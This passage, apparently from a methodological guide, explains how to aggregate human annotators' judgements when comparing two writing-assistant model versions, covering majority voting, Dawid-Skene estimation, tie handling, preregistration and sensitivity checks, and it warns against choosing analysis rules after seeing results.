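The majority and unanimity rules also exaggerate a lead. If every annotator had a 60% chance of choosing B on every prompt, B would win 60% of pooled votes, 65% of three-person majorities and 77% of the prompts on which all three agreed. The majority figure would keep rising with more annotators per prompt, even with no change in preferences. A report that gives a majority win rate therefore needs to state how many people judged each prompt.

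Ten prompts are too few to establish any of the three results. B's pooled win rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 25 points, and if the two versions were equally good, one or the other would still win 4–0 one time in eight.

### Averages, medians, discussions and adjudicators

Averages and medians can also rank drafts differently. Suppose five annotators rate A's draft 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, and all five give B's draft a 3. B has the higher average (3.0 to 2.8), but A has the higher median (4 to 3). If the two 1s came from careless clicks, the median is the better summary. But if those two annotators found A's draft unusable, the company should know, and the median doesn't show it, since it would still be 4 if they had both given the draft a 3.

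Discussion works best when annotators can show one another evidence. Someone who missed a wrong date will usually accept the correction. When annotators disagree about usefulness, there may be no error to correct, and one who prefers brief emails may just give way. The team should record each annotator's answer before the discussion, because afterwards nobody can measure how much they disagreed.

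An expert adjudicator costs less because they look only at the disputed items. But the expert never sees errors that every annotator missed. If two annotators independently miss 30% of serious errors each, both miss 9%. That share is higher if some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

In the ten-prompt example, one expert adjudicator would decide all six split prompts, so the final score could range from 6–4 for A to 10–0 for B depending on that person's taste. Adjudication is therefore unsuitable for judging usefulness unless the company wants to measure the expert's preference, but it is reasonable for judging accuracy.

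### Weighting annotators by their accuracy

When items have true answers, a more accurate annotator deserves more weight. For questions with two possible answers, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that the best weight for an annotator who is right with probability $p$ is proportional to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

provided that errors are independent. An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 65% of the time gets 0.62. The better annotator outvotes three of the weaker ones, whose weights add up to 1.86.

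If all annotators are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule becomes a majority vote. A majority vote can be the best rule even when accuracies differ somewhat. With accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70%, any two annotators outweigh the third, so weighting never changes the answer. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) derives more general conditions under which a majority vote gives the same labels as the optimal rule. According to *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026), the two can differ when some answers are more common than others, when annotators differ in reliability, or when one kind of mistake is more frequent or more serious than another.

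Usually nobody knows the annotators' accuracy in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it without knowing the true answers. Their problem was a set of patient histories that several doctors had taken. The method has four steps:

1. For each item, give every possible answer a starting probability, such as its share of the votes.
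2. Treat those probabilities as correct. Estimate how common each true answer is, and how often each annotator gives each answer when a particular answer is true.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probabilities for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Let $\pi_k$ be the share of items whose true answer is $k$, and let $\theta_m(j \mid k)$ be the probability that annotator $m$ answers $j$ when the truth is $k$. If $z_{im}$ is that annotator's answer on item $i$, step 3 is

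$$P(\text{truth}_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k).$$

In step 2, the estimate of $\theta_m(j \mid k)$ is the sum of $P(\text{truth}_i = k)$ over the items that annotator $m$ answered with $j$, divided by the same sum over all the items $m$ judged.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the method overrules a majority. With their numbers, suppose 20% of drafts contain a serious error and three annotators have these habits:

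| Annotator | Flags a draft with a serious error | Flags a draft without one | Answer on this draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Error |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Error |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | No error |

The two possibilities have relative weights of

$$0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.10 = 0.00975 \quad\text{(error)},$$

$$0.8 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.80 = 0.0768 \quad\text{(no error)},$$

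so the probability of a serious error is 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768) = 11%, despite the 2–1 vote. Part of this comes from the rarity of errors. If half of all drafts had one, the probability would be 34%.

An estimated probability also lets the team take into account how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a serious error is four times as bad as a false alarm, the team should treat a draft as faulty whenever the probability is above 20%. In this example, the team would still pass the draft.

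*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene over a majority vote when annotators have different patterns of error. It also describes GLAD, an extension that accounts for some items being harder than others.

The method makes two demanding assumptions, set out in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021): each annotator behaves the same way throughout, and the annotators' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Fatigue breaks the first assumption. The second fails when a confident tone leads everyone to overlook the same falsehood, and the method then counts their agreement as accuracy. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this way of inferring reliability "a popularity contest for labels".

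Dawid–Skene weights people by how well they agree with others, which is a serious problem when there is no true answer. Suppose that in the ten-prompt example, one person cast all six lone votes for B. That person chose B on every prompt, so Dawid–Skene treats their votes as uninformative and gives A the six split prompts. But that person may have read every word and consistently liked B's style.

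The team therefore doesn't use the method for usefulness, and it has too little data to use it for accuracy. Serious errors appear in 6% of A's drafts and 10% of B's, so the ten pairs that an annotator shares with colleagues would contain only one or two serious errors, far too few to estimate how often the annotator catches them.

### Counting ties

Suppose B wins 30 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 50. B's win rate is 30/50 = 60% if ties are excluded, and (30 + 25)/100 = 55% if each tie counts as half a win. The first rate covers only the comparisons in which annotators had a preference, while the second covers all 100.

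The choice can't change which of two systems is ahead, because both rates are above 50% exactly when wins outnumber losses. It doesn't change the strength of the evidence either. If the judgements are independent, the usual test statistic is

$$\frac{30-20}{\sqrt{30+20}} = 1.41$$

under both rules, which gives a p-value of about 0.16. Dropping the ties makes the lead look twice as large without making it any more certain.

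There is an exception when the analyst averages the annotators' win rates, as the writing-assistant team plans to do, because dropping ties can then change which model is ahead. Suppose one annotator prefers B on 14 pairs and A on 6, and another prefers B on 1, prefers A on 3 and calls 16 ties. With ties counted as halves, their win rates for B are 70% and 45%, an average of 57.5%. Without ties, they are 70% and 25%, an average of 47.5%, which puts A ahead. Dropping ties gives the second annotator's four decided pairs as much weight as the first annotator's twenty. The team avoids this by counting ties as halves.

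When an evaluation compares several systems, the rule for combining judgements can change their ranking. Researchers argued about this after the 2010 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, an annual competition between translation systems. Annotators ranked five translations of a sentence at a time, with ties allowed, and the organisers split each ranking into ten pairwise comparisons. A system's official score was the share of its comparisons that it won or tied.

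Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* that this rewards systems for resembling their competitors. The first two rows of the table are published scores for English to Czech, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Treatment of ties | CU-BOJAR | PC-TRANS | Online B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as a win | 65.6% | 62.1% | 70.4% |
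| A tie counts as a loss | 45.0% | 49.4% | 49.1% |
| A tie counts as half a win | 55.3% | 55.8% | 59.8% |
| Ties dropped | 56.7% | 56.6% | 62.4% |

CU-BOJAR beats PC-TRANS by 3.5 points when a tie counts as a win and loses by 4.4 when it counts as a loss. CU-BOJAR tied in about 21% of its comparisons and PC-TRANS in about 13%. With roughly 1,500 comparisons per system, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. PC-TRANS was a commercial product tuned by hand by its makers, and Bojar and colleagues suggest that its output was more often noticeably different from the other systems' output. They recommend dropping ties, which leaves the two systems nearly equal.

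Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, replied that a bigger problem than the treatment of ties was that each score averages over whichever opponents and sentences a system happened to get. A system that was often compared with strong opponents therefore looks worse than it is. In one 2011 task, CU-MARECEK beat every other system head to head, but the official score placed it third.

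Lopez proposed using the head-to-head results directly, by searching for the order that contradicts as few of them as possible. Each contradiction counts by its margin, so ranking X above Y when Y beat X by six judgements costs six. Across 25 tasks from 2010 and 2011, the totals were:

| Ranking method | Contradicted preferences |
|---|---|
| A tie counts as a win (official) | 1,140 |
| A tie counts as a loss | 1,215 |
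| Ties dropped | 979 |
| Lopez's search | 396 |

Lopez's method was bound to win this test, because it minimises the number that the test measures. The other three rows are more informative and give some support to dropping ties. However, the official score also included comparisons with a human translation, which the next two scores left out, so ties are not the only difference between them. In one Urdu-to-English task, the ranking that counted ties as wins and the ranking that counted them as losses had a correlation of only 0.19. More than half of the 25 tasks contained circular preferences, which no order can satisfy.

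A majority rule needs a way to handle items with no majority, such as one where three annotators answer "A", "B" and "No preference". The simplest solution is to call the item a tie.

### Items with more than one reasonable answer

Sometimes a single annotator considers two answers reasonable, but the form accepts only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues studied how this affects the choice of a model judge in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Developers usually pick the judge that best matches people's answers. The study compared forced choice, which allows one answer, with response sets, in which the annotator selects every answer that seems reasonable.

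Forced choice can make the worse judge score higher. Suppose people would accept both "fluent" and "not fluent" for 40% of texts, and only one answer for the rest. Judge X would accept the same answers as people for every text. But when forced to choose on the ambiguous texts, people pick "not fluent" and X picks "fluent", so X matches them only 60% of the time. Judge Y would accept only one answer for each text. It picks "not fluent" for the ambiguous texts and gets a tenth of the others wrong, so it matches people 94% of the time, even though the answers it would accept differ from people's on 46% of the texts.

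Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected using forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, GPT-3.5 Turbo came closest to people's forced-choice answers about the fluency of summaries on one measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate.

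These models are old, but newer ones could also resolve ambiguous cases differently from people. A larger limitation is that the existing datasets contained only people's forced answers, so the researchers collected response sets from the models but simulated the human ones under a range of assumptions. The results therefore show how large the error can be, not how often it occurs.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the ambiguity where possible by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Otherwise, researchers can collect response sets. In the simulations, having both kinds of answer for only 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for all of them. The usefulness question for A and B already offers a tie, which an annotator who would be happy with either draft can choose.

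### Minorities and the need for a decision

Many researchers object to reducing several people's answers to one label at all. Pandita and colleagues write that the practice "erases rater disagreement by treating it as noise". In the earlier example of seven annotators who like brief drafts and three who like detail, B wins 62% of pooled votes. If all ten judged every pair and the majority decided, with an even split counted as half a win, B would win 82% of pairs. With a hundred annotators in the same proportions, B would win almost every pair, and the result would not show that three in ten annotators usually prefer A.

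A company needs some rule for turning disagreeing judgements into a decision about what to release, but the rule doesn't have to be a majority vote. Suppose 30% of people find a comment toxic. A filter that removes comments when at least half of people object would keep it, and one with a 20% cut-off would remove it. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cut-off as a policy decision. The company can make that decision openly, and change it later, only if the dataset still contains the individual votes.

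Keeping the votes need not increase the number of ratings a study requires. In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, on two of the three datasets, the measures that used the most common answer to each item needed at least 2,500 ratings to detect the worse model, while three of the four measures that used the full spread of answers needed 1,000. There was little difference on the third dataset. The models were simulated, so this reduction may not carry over to real systems.

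For A and B, the team uses pooled votes, with ties as halves. A pooled win rate gives the minority's votes their full weight, but it doesn't show that there is a minority. The team therefore reports the spread next to the result. With invented numbers, the report might read:

B won 132 of 300 usefulness comparisons, lost 96 and tied 72. Counting a tie as half a win gives it a win rate of 56%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. In 60 of the ties both drafts were usable, and in 12 neither was. B's win rate ranged from 38% to 73% across the ten annotators. Two people judged each of 50 pairs. They gave different answers on 25, both preferred B on 14, both preferred A on 7, and neither had a preference on 4.

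Readers can use the first sentence to recalculate the win rate under any treatment of ties. Part of the range across annotators is due to chance, so the team also reports the annotator variance estimated by its mixed model. It publishes the individual judgements, with anonymous identifiers, so that readers can apply a different rule.

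## Fixing the rules before the judgements are seen

Readers can try other rules on the published judgements, and the team can do the same before it announces a result. Suppose the team has fixed no rules in advance and gets the invented result above, a 56% win rate for B with a margin of error of about 8 points. With that margin, the two versions could be equally good.

The company has spent months on B, so someone looks at the annotator who liked it least. That annotator finished early, and their win rate for B was 38%. Without their judgements, B's win rate is 58%. A colleague argues that ties don't show which draft is better, and dropping the ties instead of the annotator also gives 58%. Another colleague suggests a simpler test that treats the 300 judgements as independent. Tests of this kind were the most common in the studies that Steen and Markert surveyed. The test gives a p-value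 of 0.017, and the team announces that B has won.

Only the last suggestion is a statistical mistake. An honest analyst could defend the other two, but nobody would have asked how fast that annotator worked if B had won clearly from the start. The team keeps looking for problems until it likes the result. Sending split pairs to an adjudicator, or giving more weight to a dimension on which B did well, can bias the result in the same way.

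Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the cost of studying people limits how many versions of an experiment researchers can try. That cost doesn't limit how many analyses the team can try here, because the team pays for the judgements once and can reanalyse them in minutes. Vaccaro's example comes from experiments on language models, where trying another version is cheap. Across 2,430 ways of testing whether showing a model a number moves its estimates towards that number, the results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Those versions differed in models and prompts as well as in analysis, so changing the analysis alone would probably affect the results less.

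Even a tiny choice about scoring can change the result. *Position* (2026) re-examined automatic scores for how well a model's replies matched human values. The share of replies counted as misaligned was 26.87%, or 42.00% if scores of exactly 30 were included.

### How many extra false positives

If two systems are equally good and an analyst runs four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one is significant is

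$$1 - 0.95^4 = 18.5\%.$$

The results of four rules applied to the same judgements are correlated, because a sample that happens to favour B under one rule usually favours it under the others. If each pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive is about 16%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 9%, still nearly double the intended 5%.

Leaving one choice open can raise the false-positive rate as much as leaving several open. Suppose the analyst runs a t-test on the ten annotators' win rates and may drop any one annotator after seeing the results. If the win rates are roughly normally distributed, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 17%.

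The team can measure the effect for its own design by extending the power simulation:

1. Generate artificial judgements with the planned numbers of annotators and pairs, but make A and B equally good on average. Keep the differences between annotators and between requests.
2. Apply the planned rule and record whether the result is significant.
3. Apply every other rule that someone on the team might defend, such as dropping the annotator who agrees least with the others, excluding ties, or using another dimension. The artificial answers on that dimension need a realistic correlation with usefulness.
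4. Record whether any of the rules gave a significant result.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and compare the two shares.

The share for the planned rule should be close to 5%. If it is much higher, the test itself is faulty and the team should fix it first. The second share is the false-positive rate of an analyst who keeps trying rules until one gives a significant result.

### Three deadlines

"In advance" can mean three different times, and each protects against something different.

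| Deadline | What the team must have fixed | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection starts | The questions, prompts, annotators, sample size and stopping rule | Adding judgements until the result is significant, or changing a question that favours A |
| Before anyone reads a judgement | Exclusions, ties, missing judgements, the aggregation rule and the statistical model | Choosing a rule because of how the votes fell |
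| Before anyone reveals which label is B | Any remaining decision, such as what to do about a faulty session | Choosing a rule because it helps B |

The team should set all the rules by the first deadline if it can. The second deadline is useful when something unexpected happens during collection. For example, a colleague who sees only the completion log can report that one annotator skipped eight pairs, and the team can decide what to do without knowing any of the answers.

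The third deadline gives the weakest protection. An analyst who sees only X and Y can't deliberately help B, but can still try four rules and report the one that shows a difference. This finds a false difference as often as before, though the difference is now as likely to favour A as B.

A team can exclude annotators for low agreement only after reading their judgements. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers excluded one annotator who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56). Some annotator will always have the lowest agreement, so a team that wants to exclude people on this basis has to set the threshold before it sees the agreement figures.

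### Using a pilot to choose the rule

A pilot can show that a rule doesn't work. For instance, annotators may call so many ties that a majority rule leaves most pairs without a winner. The team can then choose a better rule, as long as the pilot judgements don't count towards the final result.

Suppose the team tries four rules on the pilot judgements and picks the one that gives B the largest lead. Part of that lead is luck, and including the pilot judgements in the final result would inflate B's lead there too. If the team leaves them out and applies the rule only to new judgements, the false-positive rate stays at 5%, because the new judgements had no influence on the choice of rule. The rule may still be a poor measure of what the team wants to know.

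The new judgements have to come from new people as well as new prompts. A pilot annotator who likes brief drafts will still like them in the main study, so a rule that suits this taste would have an advantage in both studies. The three people who tested the writing-assistant rubric therefore don't take part in the main study.

For *QFrBLiMP*, a test of Quebec French grammar, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) had annotators practise on 15 pairs of sentences, then adjusted the guidelines and left those pairs out of the final dataset. The same twelve annotators did the main work, but reusing annotators matters less when they judge grammar than when they judge taste.

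Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose what they tried in the pilot, and allows staged plans if the rule for moving between stages is fixed beforehand. The writing-assistant team could write: "If annotators call a tie on more than 60% of pilot pairs, we will ask for a graded preference instead."

### The plan for A and B

The team's plan fits on a page.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | B's win rate on usefulness, across requests that users sent in the chosen month and people like the annotators |
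| Prompts | 250 random requests, one per user: 175 for emails and 75 for other texts. Each version writes one draft with the product's normal settings. |
| Annotators | Ten for usefulness and ten others for accuracy. All write emails and reports at work and use a writing assistant, and none helped to build B. |
| Order | Each annotator judges 30 pairs in random order, with B on the left in 15. Two people see each shared pair with the sides swapped. |
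| Primary outcome | B's usefulness win rate |
| Exclusions | Any usefulness annotator who chooses the same side in 25 or more of 30 pairs, and anyone the supervisor sees pasting drafts into a chatbot |
| Ties | "Both usable" and "neither usable" each count as half a win for A and half for B. |
| Missing judgements | A replacement recruited in the same way judges the missing pairs within two weeks. The team leaves out any that are still missing and doesn't count them as ties. A refusal or a broken-off draft is an output, and annotators judge it as it stands. |
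| Aggregation rule | Pooled votes, with equal weight for every judgement |
| Disputed items | For usefulness, both answers stand. For accuracy, if two annotators disagree about a serious error, an editor who doesn't know which version wrote the draft decides. |
| Model | An ordinal mixed model and the average of the annotators' win rates. The team reports the wider 95% confidence interval. If the mixed model fails to converge, it uses the average alone. |
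| Sample size | 300 judgements for usefulness and 300 for accuracy, enough to detect a usefulness lead of 13 to 14 points with 80% power |
| Stopping rule | Collection ends when the 600 judgements are complete, with no interim look and no extension. |
| Accuracy gate | B passes if the 95% confidence interval for its serious-error rate minus A's lies entirely below two percentage points. |
| Secondary outcomes | B's win rate on emails, its win rate on other texts, and the difference in minor errors, with Holm's correction |
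| No clear difference | The interval for B's usefulness win rate includes 50%. |
| Decision | B replaces A only if its interval lies entirely above 50% and it passes the accuracy gate. |

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive among the three secondary outcomes at 5% or less. The analyst compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3 = 0.017, the next with 0.05/2 = 0.025 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The primary outcome needs no correction because there is only one.

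The team chooses the stricter of its two options for the accuracy gate, even though it will often fail a version exactly as accurate as A. If a version had serious errors in 10% of its drafts, against 6% for A, the looser option would still pass it about 38% of the time. The company would rather delay a good version than send customers wrong dates. If B wins on usefulness but fails the gate, the company will pay for a larger accuracy study.

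Under this plan, the invented result of 56% counts as "no clear difference", so the company keeps A for now. The result does not count as evidence that the versions are equally good. To claim that, the team would need an interval that fits inside a range it considers unimportant, such as 45% to 55%. With a margin of error of 8 points, the interval is 16 points wide, which is too wide to fit inside that 10-point range.

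The plan has to cover every combination of answers that could occur. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) gives a good example for panels of five. A system wins with three votes, and the result is a tie if two annotators choose each system and the fifth calls a tie. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) also gives written rules, including one that counts a tie and a single vote for B as a win for B. If the votes were pooled, with a tie counting as half a win, the same two answers would give B only 1.5 wins out of 2. Both methods are reasonable, so the team should choose its own before seeing which helps B.

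*Whose Gold?* (2026) shows that leaving the tie-breaking rule open can affect the results. One hypothetical rule disturbed its ranking of six models (a rank correlation of 0.467, equivalent to 4 of the 15 pairs changing order), while the mirror image of that rule did not. The main analysis avoids the choice by using only items on which the annotators within each group were unanimous, which leaves out the disputed items.

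Belz (2024) argues that many mistakes in human evaluations come from carrying out the steps by hand, and recommends defining the steps in advance so that as many as practical can be automated. A team that writes its analysis as code and runs it on artificial judgements will find cases the analysis doesn't cover when the program stops or gives an absurd result.

### Preregistration

The team can also preregister its plan on a public site where nobody can alter it afterwards, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, argued for preregistration in natural language processing (NLP). They searched the field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned the practice.

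They mainly argue that preregistration separates exploratory research, in which people look for patterns and form hypotheses, from confirmatory research, in which they test a hypothesis they already had. A pattern found by searching is much more likely to be due to chance, and readers can't tell which kind of research they are reading about unless the researchers recorded the hypothesis first. Writing the plan also forces researchers to think through their method while they can still change it.

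van Miltenburg and colleagues prefer *registered reports*, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. Reviewers can then correct a bad design before anyone spends money on it, and a study that finds no difference is as likely to appear as one that does.

They concede that a plan can leave gaps, that a dishonest researcher can register a study after running it, and that preregistration doesn't make a theory any better. They propose exploring first and then running a preregistered study on new data, in response to the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who wrote that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses without looking at the data. They also suggest that researchers could preregister the human evaluation alone.

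Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, replied with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny and Socart. Socart, the sceptic, points out that researchers can look at the data before they register. In his example, Hippocrates is studying ten soldiers with brain lesions. He could look at all ten, register only the hypothesis that fits, and then "test" it on the same soldiers. Zeny answers that researchers should register before they collect data. Socart objects that few NLP papers collect new data, so this would seldom apply.

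That objection rarely applies to human evaluations, because the judgements are nearly always new. Van Miltenburg and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data (the test set, the models' outputs and the human judgements) and consider it typically fine to register when only the test set exists. The writing-assistant team can register before either version has produced a draft.

Socart also worries that preregistration would become a badge of honour and push students towards safe, predictable studies. Zeny replies that exploratory work would not need to be preregistered. Vaccaro agrees and adds that a surprising finding is more credible when researchers label it as exploratory and then confirm it. Neither answer fully meets the objection, because journals could still favour preregistered studies. But comparing A with B is already confirmatory, and a company deciding what to release has no reason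 to prefer a more adventurous question.

Researchers don't have to predict a winner in their plan. Vaccaro notes that they can register what they will estimate and how, and the plan for A and B does this. Leaving out a prediction also addresses the worry that people who have publicly predicted a result will defend it by searching harder for an analysis that supports it.

Some of the objections concern academic publishing more than evaluation. Researchers could claim an idea by registering it and never do the work, and reviewing every plan would take too much time. Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers would assess each plan, so these objections apply much less to a page that a team uploads without review. A company can also keep the page private until it announces the result. As of 2021, the registration site AsPredicted let pages stay private indefinitely, and the Open Science Framework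 let them stay private for up to four years.

Søgaard and colleagues propose limiting preregistration to research where a false positive could do serious harm, such as legal or medical decision support. They argue that other mistakes in NLP do little harm, because researchers share their work openly and others soon correct the errors. I find this less convincing for human evaluations than for experiments that anyone can rerun on a computer. Repeating a study with twenty supervised annotators costs thousands of pounds, and nobody outside a company can repeat its private comparisons.

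### Uptake and effects

Preregistration is still rare in this field. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of conflicts between Chinese laws, describes it as uncommon in NLP. Its researchers registered a fixed number of runs, a decision rule and a promise not to extend the study. The core list that Mei and colleagues used doesn't include preregistration. Many papers, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found, don't say how the researchers resolved disagreements, let alone when they chose the rule for doing so.

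The studies that do register their plans vary in how much a reader can check. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the plan's exact time and its *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, but acknowledges that only the researchers' private repository records the time. A reader can therefore use the hash to confirm that a copy of the plan is unchanged, but not that the plan came before the data. A public registration site provides evidence of both.

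*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that outsiders can compare a study with its plan only if the plan is specific enough. A rule such as "We will exclude low-quality annotators" would permit nearly any exclusion. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for comparing registrations with papers.

The evidence that preregistration changes results comes mainly from psychology and related fields. Vaccaro cites three studies, from 2019 to 2024, in which preregistered research tended to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if fixed plans reduce false positives. But nobody randomly assigned researchers to preregister, and those who do may be more careful or study different questions. I know of no comparable evidence for human evaluations of language models.

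*No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) is a recent NLP example of a team publishing an unwelcome result. The team tested whether giving a transcription tool background about an interview reduced its errors, and found no detectable change. They had frozen the hypotheses and the analysis code, and they disclosed what they had seen in the pilot. They also checked afterwards that the background had reached the tool, because if it hadn't, the result wouldn't show whether background helps.

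### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

A team that doesn't want to start from scratch can use the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form that first appeared in 2021. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents the third version, which has five sections covering the study's resources, the systems, the outputs and annotators, the qualities judged, and ethics. The team completes the fourth section once for each quality, so A and B would need one copy for usefulness and one for accuracy.

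Belz and Thomson recommend completing the sheet as part of a preregistration, when the design is final and before the experiment runs. After that, the design should not change, though the team can update facts such as the final number of annotators. The sheet has fields for the exact question that annotators see, the power analysis, the quality checks, the method of combining responses and the significance test. Beauchemin and colleagues used an earlier version of the sheet for their grammar study.

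The sheet documents a study well, but it has no separate questions about ties, missing judgements, the primary outcome, or which result would count as no clear difference between A and B. The number of annotators it records leaves out anyone the team excluded, so a team that started with twelve people and dropped two would enter ten. A team should attach its own plan to the sheet and report the number of annotators both before and after exclusions.

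### When the plan fails

Suppose the team discovers after the sessions that the interface cut off the end of B's draft in 20 pairs, and the plan has no rule for this. Keeping those pairs is unfair to B, but dropping them means making a new choice after the judgements have been collected.

The team first records what happened, what it wants to change, and which results anyone had seen by then. If possible, someone who hasn't seen the results decides what to do. The team then reports two results side by side, the planned one with all the pairs and one without the 20 pairs, and explains why the planned one is flawed. If the two lead to different decisions, the team should have new annotators judge the complete drafts.

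*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of AI agents' memory, lists every planned analysis beside any deviation from it. Because of a mathematical error, one plan gave a relationship as minus one half instead of plus one half. The researchers reported the mistake and left the original document unedited. They also labelled a comparison they had added later.

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), an experiment on how people understand alerts under time pressure, used a different exclusion rule from the one its researchers had registered. They refitted the main results under the registered rule, and the conclusions stayed the same. They also reported that one result was the opposite of what they had predicted. I would present the registered analysis before the alternative, because otherwise the main result depends on a choice made after registration.

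Showing the result under other reasonable rules is called a *sensitivity check*. For the invented result, it might look like this:

| Rule | B's win rate |
|---|---|
| Planned rule | 56% |
| Ties excluded | 58% |
| Each annotator left out in turn | 54% to 58% |
| Only shared pairs on which both annotators gave the same answer | 64% |

B is ahead under every rule, so its lead doesn't depend on one annotator or on the treatment of ties. The 64% comes from only 25 pairs. The conclusion is still "no clear difference", because the team chose the rule in the first row in advance.

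Leaving out one annotator at a time is a useful check even when agreement is low. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people compared research proposals written by language models, and agreement on the winner was only 0.238 (Krippendorff's alpha). Removing any one annotator did not change the ranking of the models. But this check can't detect a taste that all the annotators share.

The team should list its sensitivity checks in the plan and report all of them, since otherwise it could report only those that support its conclusion. If a check reverses the result, the report should name the choice responsible.
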